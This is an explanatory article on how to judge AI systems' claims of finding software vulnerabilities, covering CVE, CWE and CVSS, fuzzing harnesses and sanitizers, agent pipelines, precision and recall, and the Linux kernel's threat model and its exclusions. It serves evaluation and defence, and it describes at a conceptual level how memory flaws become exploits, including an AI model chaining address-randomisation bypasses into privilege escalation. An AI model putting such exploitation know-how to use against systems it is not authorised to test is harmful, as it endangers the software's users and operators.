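# How to judge whether an AI system has really found a software vulnerability: threat models, weakness classes and standards of proof

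## What counts as finding a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's data or shutting down a server. People have long looked for such flaws by reading code and running automated tests. Since about 2024, they have also used systems built on large language models, which now report thousands of flaws. It is hard to judge whether these reports are correct because people say a system "found a vulnerability" when it has produced anything from a suspicious line of code to a working attack.

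The question became pressing in 2026 because the number of reported vulnerabilities rose sharply. In *SoK*, a review of what language models can do in this field, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new records from January to October in the CVE list, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. By 18 November the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). It is unclear how much of the growth comes from AI. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool at all, so that share is a minimum. The limiting step is now triage, the checking of incoming reports to decide which are real, which matter for security and how severe they are. Valsorda (2026), a former lead of the security team for the programming language Go, writes in *Vulnerability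 Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck is "not finding potential issues but assessing which ones are real".

### From bug to exploit

A small program that greets its users might reserve a sixteen-byte buffer (a fixed stretch of memory) for a name and copy in whatever the user types without checking the length. If someone types a forty-byte name, the extra bytes overwrite whatever the program kept in the neighbouring memory.

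This is a bug, meaning behaviour that the developers did not intend. It is also an instance of a weakness, which is a type of flaw that can make software vulnerable. The weakness here is writing past the end of a buffer. Whether the bug is a vulnerability depends on where the program runs and who can give it input, which these few lines of code don't show. If the program runs on a laptop and only the laptop's owner ever types a name, the owner can crash a program that they could have closed anyway. If the same lines run in a server that greets strangers over the internet, any stranger may be able to crash it for everybody else, so the flaw is a vulnerability. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, such as a name that crashes the server or, with far more work, one that makes the server run the stranger's own commands.

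A bug can sit in a program for years before it becomes a vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bug, which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the pieces of each video frame, and since 2003 it had used one number to mean "no piece owns this spot". Ordinary videos never have enough pieces to reach that number. In 2010 programmers reorganised the code and, without noticing, turned the bug into a vulnerability. A video with enough pieces to reach the number could now make the decoder write outside its memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues still expect that an exploit that does more than cause a crash would be hard to build, because the flaw gives an attacker only a few misplaced bytes.

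### What CVE, CWE and CVSS record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Authorised organisations, many of which make the affected software, assign the identifiers and publish the records. Each record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw if known, and point to a public source. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that somebody can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality (by reading secret data), integrity (by altering data) or availability (by putting it out of service). Behaviour that does not affect security should not count.

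The CVE rules are more relaxed about proof. An organisation needs only "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, and if it cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should lean towards assigning an identifier. A CVE identifier therefore shows that an authorised body judged the flaw to be real, or at least could not rule it out, but not that anybody has built an exploit. The rules also affect how many vulnerabilities are counted. Two flaws that developers can fix independently should get two identifiers, whereas a buffer overflow that happens only when a number elsewhere grows too large for its storage counts as one vulnerability, even though it involves two errors.

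The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE maintains, is a catalogue of types of weakness. MITRE's *About CWE* describes a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The laptop example shows why this wording is cautious. Writing outside a buffer is CWE-787, according to OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. The greeting server's flaw would share that number with every other flaw of its type, but would have its own CVE identifier.

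The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are "critical". *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, says that CVSS does not measure risk. A CVSS score is also not evidence that a flaw exists, since anyone can calculate a score for an imaginary one.

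AI systems often attach severity ratings to their own reports, and the evidence on the accuracy of those ratings is mixed. Carlini and colleagues had expert contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and they chose exactly the same severity level as the model in 89% of them. But in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the severity ratings of 14 out of 27 findings did not match, and 13 of those were too high. That sample is small, but Help Net Security's explanation would apply widely: severity depends on how people deploy the software and what an attacker needs beforehand, and source code seldom shows either.

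### Fuzzers, sanitizers and agents

Fuzzing was the main automatic way to find flaws like the one in the greeting program long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program invalid, unexpected or random data in search of interesting inputs, according to the *Glossary* of FuzzBench, a Google service for comparing fuzzers. It usually needs a harness, a small program that passes those inputs to one part of a larger one. For the greeting server, the harness would call the copying code directly, with each new input as the name. Many fuzzers also record which inputs reach code that earlier inputs missed and build their next inputs from those, according to Fuchsia's *fuzz testing* guide.

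Entering a forty-byte name is easier than noticing the damage it does. The surplus bytes may fall on memory that the program never uses again, in which case it greets the user and carries on. A sanitizer solves this problem with checks that the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) adds to the program. When the program misuses memory or another resource, these checks stop it and report the error. Here the sanitizer serves as the oracle, the automatic check that decides whether a test run showed the flaw. An oracle detects only what its designers built it to detect. AddressSanitizer, the best-known sanitizer for memory errors, can establish that the copying code wrote out of bounds, but not whether a stranger could ever send that code a long name.

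An AI agent can use all these tools and can also read the code. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that nothing checks the length of the name. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code if useful, and tries again if it was wrong. At the end it either states that it found no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input or script offered as a demonstration, whether or not anyone has checked it. Before the search, the researchers have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold interesting bugs. They then start separate agents on different files, beginning with the most promising.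 A final agent judges whether each report is real and interesting. This helps filter the reports but adds little independent evidence, because one copy of a model is checking another.

The internet company Cloudflare ran a more elaborate version on over fifty of its own code repositories. In Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), around fifty agents search at once, each for one class of attack in one area. Another agent, which has different instructions and cannot submit findings, then tries to disprove each result. When a flaw is in shared code, further agents trace whether input from an outside attacker can reach the flaw. (Cloudflare calls this system a "harness", a word also used for the small test program that a fuzzer needs.) Cloudflare found that models did better when asked separately whether the code was buggy and whether an attacker could reach the bug.

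How easily an oracle can confirm a flaw also affects which flaws AI systems find. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), AI finds memory errors most easily because a crash or a memory checker confirms a candidate with almost no effort, and AI developers aim their searches at them for that reason. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and every one proved real. This is a strong result for memory errors, but much weaker evidence about flaws such as a missing permission check, which can give data to the wrong person without crashing the program.

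### Three claims in one

Anyone who says "the system found a vulnerability" is making three claims: that a specified kind of attacker could use the flaw, that the flaw is of a specified type, and that specified evidence shows it. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, as the greeting program illustrates.

Suppose a report describes an out-of-bounds write and includes a forty-byte name that makes AddressSanitizer stop the program. The report classifies the bug correctly, and its evidence is sound. But this copy of the program reads the name from a settings file that only the server's administrator can edit, and the administrator already has full control of the machine. The "remote attacker" in the report has no way to supply the name. The AI system has found a bug that the developers should probably fix, but it has not found a vulnerability.

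Suppose now that the name comes from strangers, and that the report's test crashes an ordinary copy of the server, one without a sanitizer, by sending a long name over the network. The test demonstrates that a stranger can stop the service. But the report wrongly calls the flaw a use-after-free, which means that a program goes on using memory it has already given back. A developer who trusts that label will search for memory that the program released too early and may leave the missing length check alone. How much the mistake matters depends on the purpose of the report. The server's owner has still learned of a real danger, but the wrong label would count as an error in a study that grades systems on the type of flaw.

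A report can also describe a real flaw correctly without giving good evidence for it. Suppose the server has the flaw, strangers can reach it, and the report correctly describes it as an out-of-bounds write. But the agent's harness calls the copying code with no name, which the real server never does, and this causes a real crash that has nothing to do with the name's length. The same harness would have crashed even with the length check in place, so the test gives no reason to believe the report. Someone who already knew about the flaw might still give the system full marks because its description is accurate.

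Published sources set different standards for these claims. Cloudflare treats a suspected flaw without a working proof as speculation. *Antiproof* (2026), a study of a system that generates proofs of exploitability, requires an exploitable vulnerability to give an attacker a new capability on a deployed system or a user's system, such as reading a file or getting past a login. A flaw that the attacker cannot reach does not qualify. The CVE rules also require a security impact, but they accept reasonable evidence of it. A report on the greeting server could therefore receive a CVE identifier without meeting *Antiproof*'s standard, which would require someone to demonstrate the attack.

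### Precision and recall

Once researchers have defined what counts as a real vulnerability, they can measure how often a system is right. Suppose a tester takes 100 pieces of code and knows that exactly 20 contain a flaw. The system reports 25 as flawed, and 15 of those reports are correct.

| | Flaw present | No flaw present |
|---|---|---|
| **System reports a flaw** | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
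| **System reports nothing** | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) |

Suppose a system reports 25 findings, 15 of them real, in code that contains 20 vulnerabilities. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that the system reported, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Improving one often worsens the other. A system that reports only the finding it is most confident in can reach 100% precision but miss nearly every vulnerability, while one that flags every piece of code has 100% recall but is useless. Cloudflare tuned its agents to over-report so that they would miss less, and accepted the extra noise.

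On real software, reviewers can fill in only the top row of the table. They can sort the system's reports into true and false, but nobody knows how many flaws the system missed. FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer missed its vulnerability for sixteen years. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate systems by precision. They cite, for example, independent firms that confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview. That figure covers only assessed findings, and according to Help Net Security, no human has checked most of what the model reported.

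To measure recall, researchers have to use code whose flaws they already know, either because developers fixed them earlier or because someone planted them. The result covers only those known flaws. If the system reports a real flaw that is not on the list, a strict comparison with the list counts it as a false positive. For the 112 Firefox bugs, precision was perfect, but the number of bugs the model missed in Firefox is unknown.

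## Threat models: who the attacker is and which boundary is crossed

The greeting program in the previous section ran the same code on its owner's laptop and on a public server, but it was dangerous only on the server because the threat model was different. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they control at the start, and which protections they must not be able to break. Source code and crash reports seldom contain this information, so anyone judging an AI system's findings has to get it from somewhere else.

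### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's position (somewhere on the internet, for instance, or logged in to the machine), the privileges they start with and the inputs they control. It also lists the assets the software must protect, the configuration it runs in and what counts as a gain for the attacker. This differs from an AI developer's threat model, which describes who might misuse its model. Such misuse is the concern behind the "dual-use risks" in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

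Changing one part of the threat model can reverse the verdict on the same code. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps different users' programs apart. Its developers normally assume that it can rely on the machine underneath it. A mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2023) comes from developers who cannot assume this because they work on confidential computing, which aims to let a customer run a virtual machine (the guest) on somebody else's computer (the host) without trusting the host. They therefore treat the host as the attacker and name two assets, the guest's private memory and the running of its code. Merely stopping the guest from working does not count as a gain for the host, which is reasonable because whoever owns a computer can always switch it off.

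| Part | Public greeting server | Linux kernel with default settings | Linux guest on an untrusted host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Anywhere on the internet | Logged in to the machine | In control of the host |
| **Starting privileges** | None | Those of an ordinary user | Full control of the host, none inside the guest |
| **Controlled inputs** | The name | Requests that the user's programs make to the kernel | Data that the host passes to the guest |
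| **Protected assets** | The service and its memory | Other users' data, the kernel itself, the machine's availability | The guest's private memory and running code |
| **Assumed configuration** | Current version, open to strangers | Maintained version, hardware that meets its specification | Guest set up for confidential computing |
| **Gain** | Crashing the server or running commands on it | Reading another user's files, altering the kernel, crashing the machine | Reading or altering the guest's memory, but not crashing it |

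An evaluator can settle several parts of the threat model before the search begins. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which an AI pipeline validated 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in Linux. "Local privilege escalation" means somebody who already has limited access to a machine gains powers they should not have. The term therefore specifies the attacker's starting position and gain, but not the configuration, such as which optional features the administrator has switched on.

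### What the Linux developers promise

In May 2026 the Linux kernel's developers set out their threat model in a single document. Tarreau (2026), who wrote it, explained in *Documentation* that automated tools had increased the number of security reports, but that most of the reports described ordinary bugs. Tarreau wrote the first draft in three hours and offered it as a starting point. Jonathan Corbet passed the document on to Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, and wanted it published quickly, hoping that some of the people sending reports would read it. According to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, Torvalds merged it on 15 May among the fixes for version 7.1.

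*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, begins with what the kernel should protect by default. Ordinary users can keep one another from accessing their files, the memory and activity of their running programs, the messages those programs exchange, and their network traffic. Linux also divides an administrator's authority into separate powers called capabilities. A user without elevated capabilities must not be able to alter the kernel's configuration or memory, change how other users see the file system, grant capabilities they lack, or bring down the machine. An attack on the kernel counts only if it crosses one of these trust boundaries, the lines between parties with different privileges.

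The promises depend on hardware that works to its specification. When a processor flaw breaks the separation between users, the developers usually add countermeasures, but they do not guarantee that these will work. If an administrator deliberately gives someone access to a debugging tool that exposes sensitive information, that person's use of the tool is not a breach.

A bug that lets someone break one of these promises is a security breach. A bug that helps only an attacker who has already achieved another breach is, in the document's terms, a weakness. (Here the word means a particular flaw that falls short of a vulnerability, whereas in CWE it means a type of flaw.) A failure in the kernel's self-protection measures, which are meant to stop attackers from turning certain bugs into breaches, is also a weakness, because an attacker who defeats such a measure still needs a bug to exploit.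 This rule stops researchers from counting one break-in several times, but it also leaves out flaws that make a break-in much easier.

### What they exclude

The document lists eight classes of problem as non-vulnerabilities. In each class, some part of the threat model is missing.

| Excluded class | Examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Configuration** | Outdated kernels, settings that lower security, debugging features, experimental drivers | The assumed configuration |
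| **Excess of initial privileges** | Anything the administrator's account does on the main system | An attacker who starts with less power |
| **Out of production use** | Guessing a number that is predictable only on a silent laboratory machine | Realistic conditions |
| **Hardening failures** | Bypassing a self-protection measure with no way to exploit the result | A gain |
| **Random information leaks** | Stray bytes that the attacker cannot choose, addresses in kernel memory | A gain that the attacker can use directly |
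| **Non-conforming devices and media** | Crafted file-system images, fake USB devices | Inputs that the attacker is supposed to control |
| **Physical access** | Connecting specialised hardware to the machine | The attacker's position |
| **Functional and performance regressions** | Problems that proper permissions and limits would prevent | The assumed configuration |

Some of these exclusions require the grader to judge an attacker's costs. The documentation rules out attacks that cost orders of magnitude more than they could bring in, such as building a complete keyboard emulator to retrieve seven leftover bytes of memory. That example is easy to judge, but a grader usually has to guess what a piece of data is worth to an attacker.

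A flaw can also be a vulnerability without qualifying for private handling by the kernel's security team. The team's private list is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anyone who is unsure may still report privately. So maintainers who handle a report in public do not necessarily consider the bug harmless.

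### How fair is a fair share?

According to the documentation, the kernel gives local users "a fair share" of the available resources. On 9 June 2026 Askar Safin pointed out on the mailing list that, if this is read literally, anyone who notices that the scheduler doesn't divide processor time fairly enough among programs has found a security bug. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman answered "Within reason of course" and asked readers to use their best judgement (Greg KH, 2026, *Documentation*).

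Safin also asked about fork bombs, programs that start copies of themselves until the machine can do nothing else. According to the document, ordinary users cannot make the system unresponsive through "unbounded resource exhaustion". But as Safin understood it, neither the kernel nor the distributors, who package it into complete operating systems, limit an ordinary user's memory or number of processes by default. Greg KH replied that this was the distributors' problem. The text supports that answer, because it excludes anything that proper limits would prevent, but the exclusion appears far from the promise. Safin suggested promising protection only against programs whose resources are already limited. Greg KH said that patches were welcome and that "this isn't a legal document".

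Some of Safin's other questions had clearer answers. If an ordinary user's program can crash the system, that is a security bug. If an ordinary user can create a process that even an administrator cannot kill, that "sounds like a bug", and the developers can treat it as a bug. Greg KH offered to consider other doubtful cases one at a time, since the document was mainly meant to stop the many reports that are obviously not about security.

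It works less well for grading AI systems. Suppose a system reports that one of a machine's two users can take far more than half of the processor time. One grader might see a broken promise and another a poorly tuned scheduler, and the text, which still contains both phrases that Safin questioned, would not settle the matter.

### Written, inferred and implied threat models

Linux is unusual in having such a document. Even where developers agree on a threat model, outsiders may not be able to find it. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets programs restrict their own access, had a threat model from the start, but its developers had scattered it across cover letters, commit messages and mailing-list threads. Noack (2026), in *landlock*, quotes a message in which Mickaël Salaün blamed this scattering for recurring invalid reports and proposed putting everything in one place.

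A written threat model records what the people responsible for the code intend to protect. It can still be vague, as with the fair share, and whoever writes it must pick one set of defaults for very different users. The same kernel runs in phones that their owners may leave lying about and in locked data centres.

*Antiproof* scanned 50 widely used systems and found no precise threat models that it could use, so it had language-model agents infer each project's usual deployment and trust boundaries from the official documentation. Its attacker is an untrusted actor on the far side of such a boundary, who controls what a realistic deployment receives across it, such as network requests or serialized objects (data structures that a program has packed for sending). *Antiproof* can then use the inferred threat model to rank its findings or to discard those outside the model.

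This method can cover many projects quickly, but the agents may misread the documentation, and the documentation may not match how people use the software. Suppose the greeting server's developers recommend running it only on a private network. An agent might infer that no stranger can reach the server and discard the long-name crash, even though some customers have put the server on the internet. It could also report a flaw that the developers never meant to guard against. *Antiproof* acknowledges that its system may produce such out-of-scope reports. Ranking doubtful findings low is safer than discarding them, because a reviewer can still correct the agent's mistake.

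Other studies never state a threat model, so it is set by default by the test harness. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a project's source code and a ready-made harness, and counts the distinct crashes the model can cause through it. Its rule is that "any non-harness fault triggered through the harness is in scope". In effect, the attacker is anyone who can supply input to the harness, and any crash counts as a gain for the attacker.

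That is a reasonable way to count bugs, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it can overcount or undercount vulnerabilities. It overcounts if the real program rejects the dangerous input before it reaches the code under test, or accepts it only from an administrator. The harness may also cover only one of the routes by which strangers can reach the program, in which case it will miss flaws on the other routes, even those an attacker could easily use.

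### Hard cases

A file-system image is a file that holds the contents of a whole disk. Mounting it attaches it to the system so that its files become available. Suppose an AI system crafts an image that makes the kernel corrupt its own memory when mounted. Kernel memory corruption can be very dangerous, but under the Linux threat model this is a regular bug, because mounting such an image is a privileged operation and the administrator is responsible for choosing what to mount. The exception is a bug in a file-system driver whose documentation describes it as hardened against hostile input.

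The verdict changes if a distributor lets ordinary users mount any USB stick they plug in, because the dangerous input can then come from someone who is not an administrator. The finding would be a vulnerability in the distributor's product, even though the faulty code is in the kernel and the kernel's developers would still call it a regular bug. A report that names only the kernel as the affected product omits the mounting policy that makes the bug a vulnerability.

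A crash that only root (the administrator's account) can cause is usually not a vulnerability, since root can shut down the machine anyway. The Linux documentation explicitly excludes such crashes. But reviewers need to check that only root can cause the crash. On many systems, ordinary users can create a user namespace, a private environment in which they hold all capabilities but should not be able to affect the rest of the machine. Even when a report is right that a bug requires the network administration capability, any user may be able to trigger it from inside such a namespace. If doing so crashes the whole machine, an ordinary user has crossed a boundary and the bug is a vulnerability.

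Address randomisation places code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to overwrite. A bypass reveals these positions, but the attacker can do nothing with them without another flaw, and the Linux documentation classes a bypass on its own as a weakness rather than a vulnerability. Leaked kernel addresses are not vulnerabilities either, although the developers want them reported and intend to fix them.

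Such bypasses still matter to attackers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview used them in exploits that raised its privileges on Linux. It makes sense to judge such a chain by what the attacker gains at the end. The flaw that corrupts memory is the vulnerability, even if exploiting it depends on a leaked address, because the leak is not a breach in its own right.

Published tallies of vulnerabilities sometimes include findings that the software project's own threat model excludes. The Hacker News (2026) reproduces OpenAI's list of vulnerabilities that its Daybreak initiative helped find. For the Linux kernel, it lists 24 local privilege-escalation exploits and eight proofs of concept for leaks of kernel addresses. Those eight would not count as vulnerabilities under the kernel's threat model.

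A harness can also cause a crash that no attacker could. Suppose the greeting server rejects long names before it calls the copying code, and nothing else calls that code. A harness that passes a forty-byte name straight to the copying code will cause a real out-of-bounds write, but the server would have rejected that name. FuzzingBrain-Bench discards crashes that happen in the harness itself, but that rule would not exclude this crash, which happens in the program's own code.

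Harnesses written by language models often make this mistake. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 true positives and 43 false crashes for the HarnessAgent system. Its harnesses had called internal functions with wrong buffer sizes, called them before the library was ready, or released memory that the library still owned. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 94% to over 99% for three earlier systems. Its own system lowered the rate to 20% by having agents check each crash. In 12 of the 20 remaining false positives that the paper examines, the agent had failed to find the rules for valid use in the library's documentation.

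*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that when the maintainers of 50 open-source projects were asked about working together on AI-written harnesses and bug reports, 58% never replied. The main concern was trust, because maintainers had already received many reports with plausible sanitizer output that was really caused by a faulty harness.

When a library offers the function to outside programmers, real callers' behavior is harder to predict. If the documentation does not tell them to check the length, some may not. The crash then points to a real problem, but only programs that pass untrusted input to the function unchecked are vulnerable.

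The last case concerns KASAN, the kernel's counterpart to AddressSanitizer. The Linux documentation excludes issues "triggered only when using features intended for development or debugging", and gives KASAN as an example. A KASAN report can still count if the flaw it reveals also occurs without KASAN. For example, if an ordinary user's request makes the kernel read one byte past the end of a buffer, that read happens whether or not KASAN is enabled to detect it.

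KASAN can also create problems of its own, because its checks use time and memory. A test may run too slowly or run out of memory only because KASAN is on. Production systems don't have that problem, so the exclusion rightly covers it. An earlier proposal by Tarreau, quoted by Obenour (2026) in *Documentation*, excluded issues that "appear only in" debugging builds. Taken literally, that would have ruled out the faulty read as well. The current word, "triggered", fits the distinction better. To apply it, a reviewer has to work out whether the same misuse of memory would occur in an ordinary build, even if nobody would see it.

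A flaw that passes this test may still not give the attacker what the report claims. If KASAN halts the test machine when it detects the faulty read, that does not show that a user can crash a production system, because a system without KASAN would have kept running. The user may learn one stray byte, but the Linux documentation does not count a small leak as a vulnerability if the attacker cannot choose what leaks.

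### Can a project define its vulnerabilities away?

The kernel's developers write the threat model, which defines the attackers they guard against. A flaw is a vulnerability only if it helps one of those attackers, so the developers also decide which flaws count. Critics can object that this gives a project a reason to write a narrow threat model, which spares it work and embarrassment. A project could reduce its number of vulnerabilities by editing a document, while its users stayed as exposed as before. An AI system that found a dangerous flaw outside the threat model would get no credit for it.

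The first two premises are true for Linux. The third is plausible whatever the developers' motives, since Tarreau wrote the document partly to reduce the number of reports that reach the security team. Malicious USB devices show why the choice matters. Greg KH had written that Android cared about them "but no one else". Obenour replied that Chrome OS certainly did, that Qubes OS, a security-focused system, probably did too, and that tools like Cellebrite's commonly attack the kernel through USB. Tarreau conceded that there could be valid reasons to disagree with the kernel's position, but said the document was meant to describe the current one.

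*Antiproof* notes that maintainers sometimes dispute a vulnerability as out of scope while attackers are already exploiting it, and cites the ShadowRay attacks on AI workloads as an example.

One reply to the objection is that developers still fix excluded flaws. The Linux documentation asks people to report them and says developers will treat them like any other bug. Tarreau even argued that regular bugs tend to be handled faster, because developers can discuss them openly and don't have to press secretive reporters for details. This is one developer's experience, without figures, but it weakens the claim that users stay exactly as exposed. Users who install only the updates marked as security fixes could still miss the repair.

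Another reply is that the project's threat model is not the only one. According to the documentation, distributors have their own, and the confidential-computing developers had adopted a threat model with a different attacker by 2023. An evaluator can therefore record that a flaw lies outside the kernel's threat model but inside that of Chrome OS, and credit the AI system for finding it. This answers the objection for grading, but it does less to get the flaw fixed. Obenour could not see how a group that cared about USB security was supposed to take responsibility for it. Greg KH wanted such groups to send patches, and Tarreau suggested that they become co-maintainers of the code they cared about.

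Finally, once a project has published where it draws the line, outsiders can dispute it. Tarreau called the new documents "probably perfectible" and planned to improve them in small steps. Two days before the merge, Corbet broadened a passage that treated only one capability as the mark of an administrator, because several others confer similar power. Safin noticed that the document described a log file as readable by ordinary users when only root could read it, and the current version names a different file.

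The rule on USB devices has also changed slightly. The May version excluded all fake USB devices, and only file-system drivers could count as hardened against hostile input. The current version still excludes fake devices by default, but device drivers can now count as hardened too. If the developers of a USB driver harden it and document that they have done so, a malicious device that breaks it can count as an attacker.

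## Weakness classes: how flaws are sorted and labelled

A threat model helps a grader decide whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. To show developers what kind of mistake to repair, people sort flaws into weakness classes, usually with MITRE's CWE catalogue. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

### How CWE is built

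Every weakness in CWE has one of four levels of abstraction. Pillars are the broadest, and MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* describes them as weaknesses that cannot be made more abstract. Classes are the next level down and usually apply to any programming language or technology. A base weakness has enough detail to suggest how to detect or prevent it, and a variant is specific to one kind of product, language or technology. MITRE also measures detail by counting "dimensions", such as the behaviour involved (e.g. writing) and the resource affected (e.g. a memory buffer). A class typically specifies one or two dimensions, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

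MITRE also publishes views, which arrange the entries for different readers. One view contains every weakness, under ten pillars. Another gives software developers about 400 weaknesses under familiar topics. A third has only about 130. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds information to CVE records, typically choose their labels from this third view. The topic headings within views are not weaknesses. MITRE called them categories, which people confused with classes, until it renamed them groupings in version 5.0.

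MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* asks people to label a vulnerability by its root cause, such as "missing authentication", rather than by what an attacker achieves, such as "gain privileges", which doesn't point to a CWE entry. Labellers should choose a base or variant where possible, a class only if nothing more precise fits, and never a grouping. Each entry also has a usage mark: allowed, allowed after careful review, discouraged or prohibited.

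### One overflow, several correct labels

In the greeting program, the buffer that the overlong name overflows could be on the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running. At least four CWE entries would then correctly describe the flaw.

| Level | Entry | What the label conveys | MITRE's usage mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class** | CWE-119, improper restriction of operations within a buffer's bounds | The program read or wrote outside a buffer | Discouraged |
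| **Base** | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | It wrote | Allowed |
| **Base** | CWE-120, copying without checking the size of the input | It wrote because nobody checked the length | Allowed after careful review |
| **Variant** | CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow | It wrote past the end of a buffer on the stack | Allowed |

MITRE's *CWE-121* lists two parents for the stack-based overflow, out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and access after the end of a buffer (CWE-788), so these entries don't form a single chain from general to specific. CWE-120 is no more specific about location than CWE-787, but it comes closer to describing the programmer's mistake. A labeller would pick CWE-121 to describe the damage most precisely and CWE-120 to identify the cause.

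Everyday terms can also be ambiguous. "Buffer overflow" can mean a write past the end of a buffer, any access past the end, or any access outside the buffer, and MITRE's *CWE-119* recommends avoiding the term when choosing a label. Version 5.0 of CWE added an "Overlaps" relationship for entries that cover some of the same weaknesses, but this doesn't tell a grader which label to accept.

### The Top 25

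Each year MITRE ranks the software weaknesses it considers most dangerous. The current list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), begins with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, is second. Missing authorization, where the software never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, is fourth. Out-of-bounds write is fifth, use-after-free seventh and out-of-bounds read eighth.

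MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) starts from 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. For each weakness, MITRE counts the records that carry its label (*n*) and averages their CVSS severity scores (*v*). It then rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

Frequency = (*n* − lowest *n*) / (highest *n* − lowest *n*)

Severity = (*v* − lowest *v*) / (highest *v* − lowest *v*)

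Danger score = 100 × frequency × severity

A weakness halfway up the frequency scale and three-quarters of the way up the severity scale would score 100 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5. Because the two values are multiplied, a weakness scores low if it is very common but nearly harmless, or severe but very rare.

The ranking also depends on how people label flaws. MITRE used to convert every label to the nearest entry in the 130-weakness view. That view has no entry for heap-based overflows (the heap is memory that a program requests while running), so MITRE counted them as out-of-bounds writes. When MITRE dropped the conversion in 2025, stack-based and heap-based overflows entered the list at 14th and 16th place, and out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth. At least part of that fall probably comes from the new way of counting.

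Severity scores are uncertain too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares CVSS ratings from 266 organisations that issue CVE identifiers with the NVD's ratings of the same vulnerabilities. For 194 of the organisations, the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight metrics behind the score. Averaging over many records will cancel out random differences, but not an organisation's tendency to rate one kind of flaw too high.

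### What evaluators use classes for

Researchers who test AI systems use weakness classes for four purposes, and a label that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Classes help researchers choose tasks. Suppose someone wants to test whether AI can find mistakes in encryption and searches the NVD for nonce reuse (CWE-323). A nonce is a number that an encryption method must not use twice with the same key. The search would miss CVE-2026-26014, an example from *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026). That flaw is nonce reuse, but the NVD labels it by its consequence, exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). Choosing tasks by class therefore requires correct labels on all records in the pool, including those the search doesn't return.

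To break results down by class, researchers need labels at a consistent level of detail. If some heap overflows carry the label CWE-122 and others CWE-787, a table will show two success rates for the same kind of flaw. Researchers can avoid this by combining results into broad groupings. MITRE bans groupings only as labels for vulnerabilities, and one of its views is designed for this kind of large-scale analysis. Each grouping also needs enough tasks for its success rate to be meaningful.

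An evaluator who uses the class to choose an oracle can tolerate more error in the labels. AddressSanitizer will report an out-of-bounds write whether the programmer forgot a length check or miscalculated the buffer's size, so mislabelling one mistake as the other doesn't matter. But if a missing permission check is labelled a memory error, the evaluator will run a memory checker that cannot detect the flaw, and a system that finds it will fail the test.

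The most demanding use of weakness classes is scoring the label a system gives. If the answer key contains only CWE-787, exact matching marks CWE-121 wrong even when the overflow is on the stack. If the grader accepts any related entry, a system can answer CWE-119 for every memory error and get full marks without identifying the specific kind of error. For fair scoring, someone has to compile a list of acceptable labels for each flaw.

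This work is still necessary when a language model judges the answers. In *VulInstruct* (2025), a GPT-5 judge and human evaluators disagreed on 9 of 50 cases. Some disagreements arose because the benchmark's labels were wrong, or were so broad that the judge accepted partial matches too readily.

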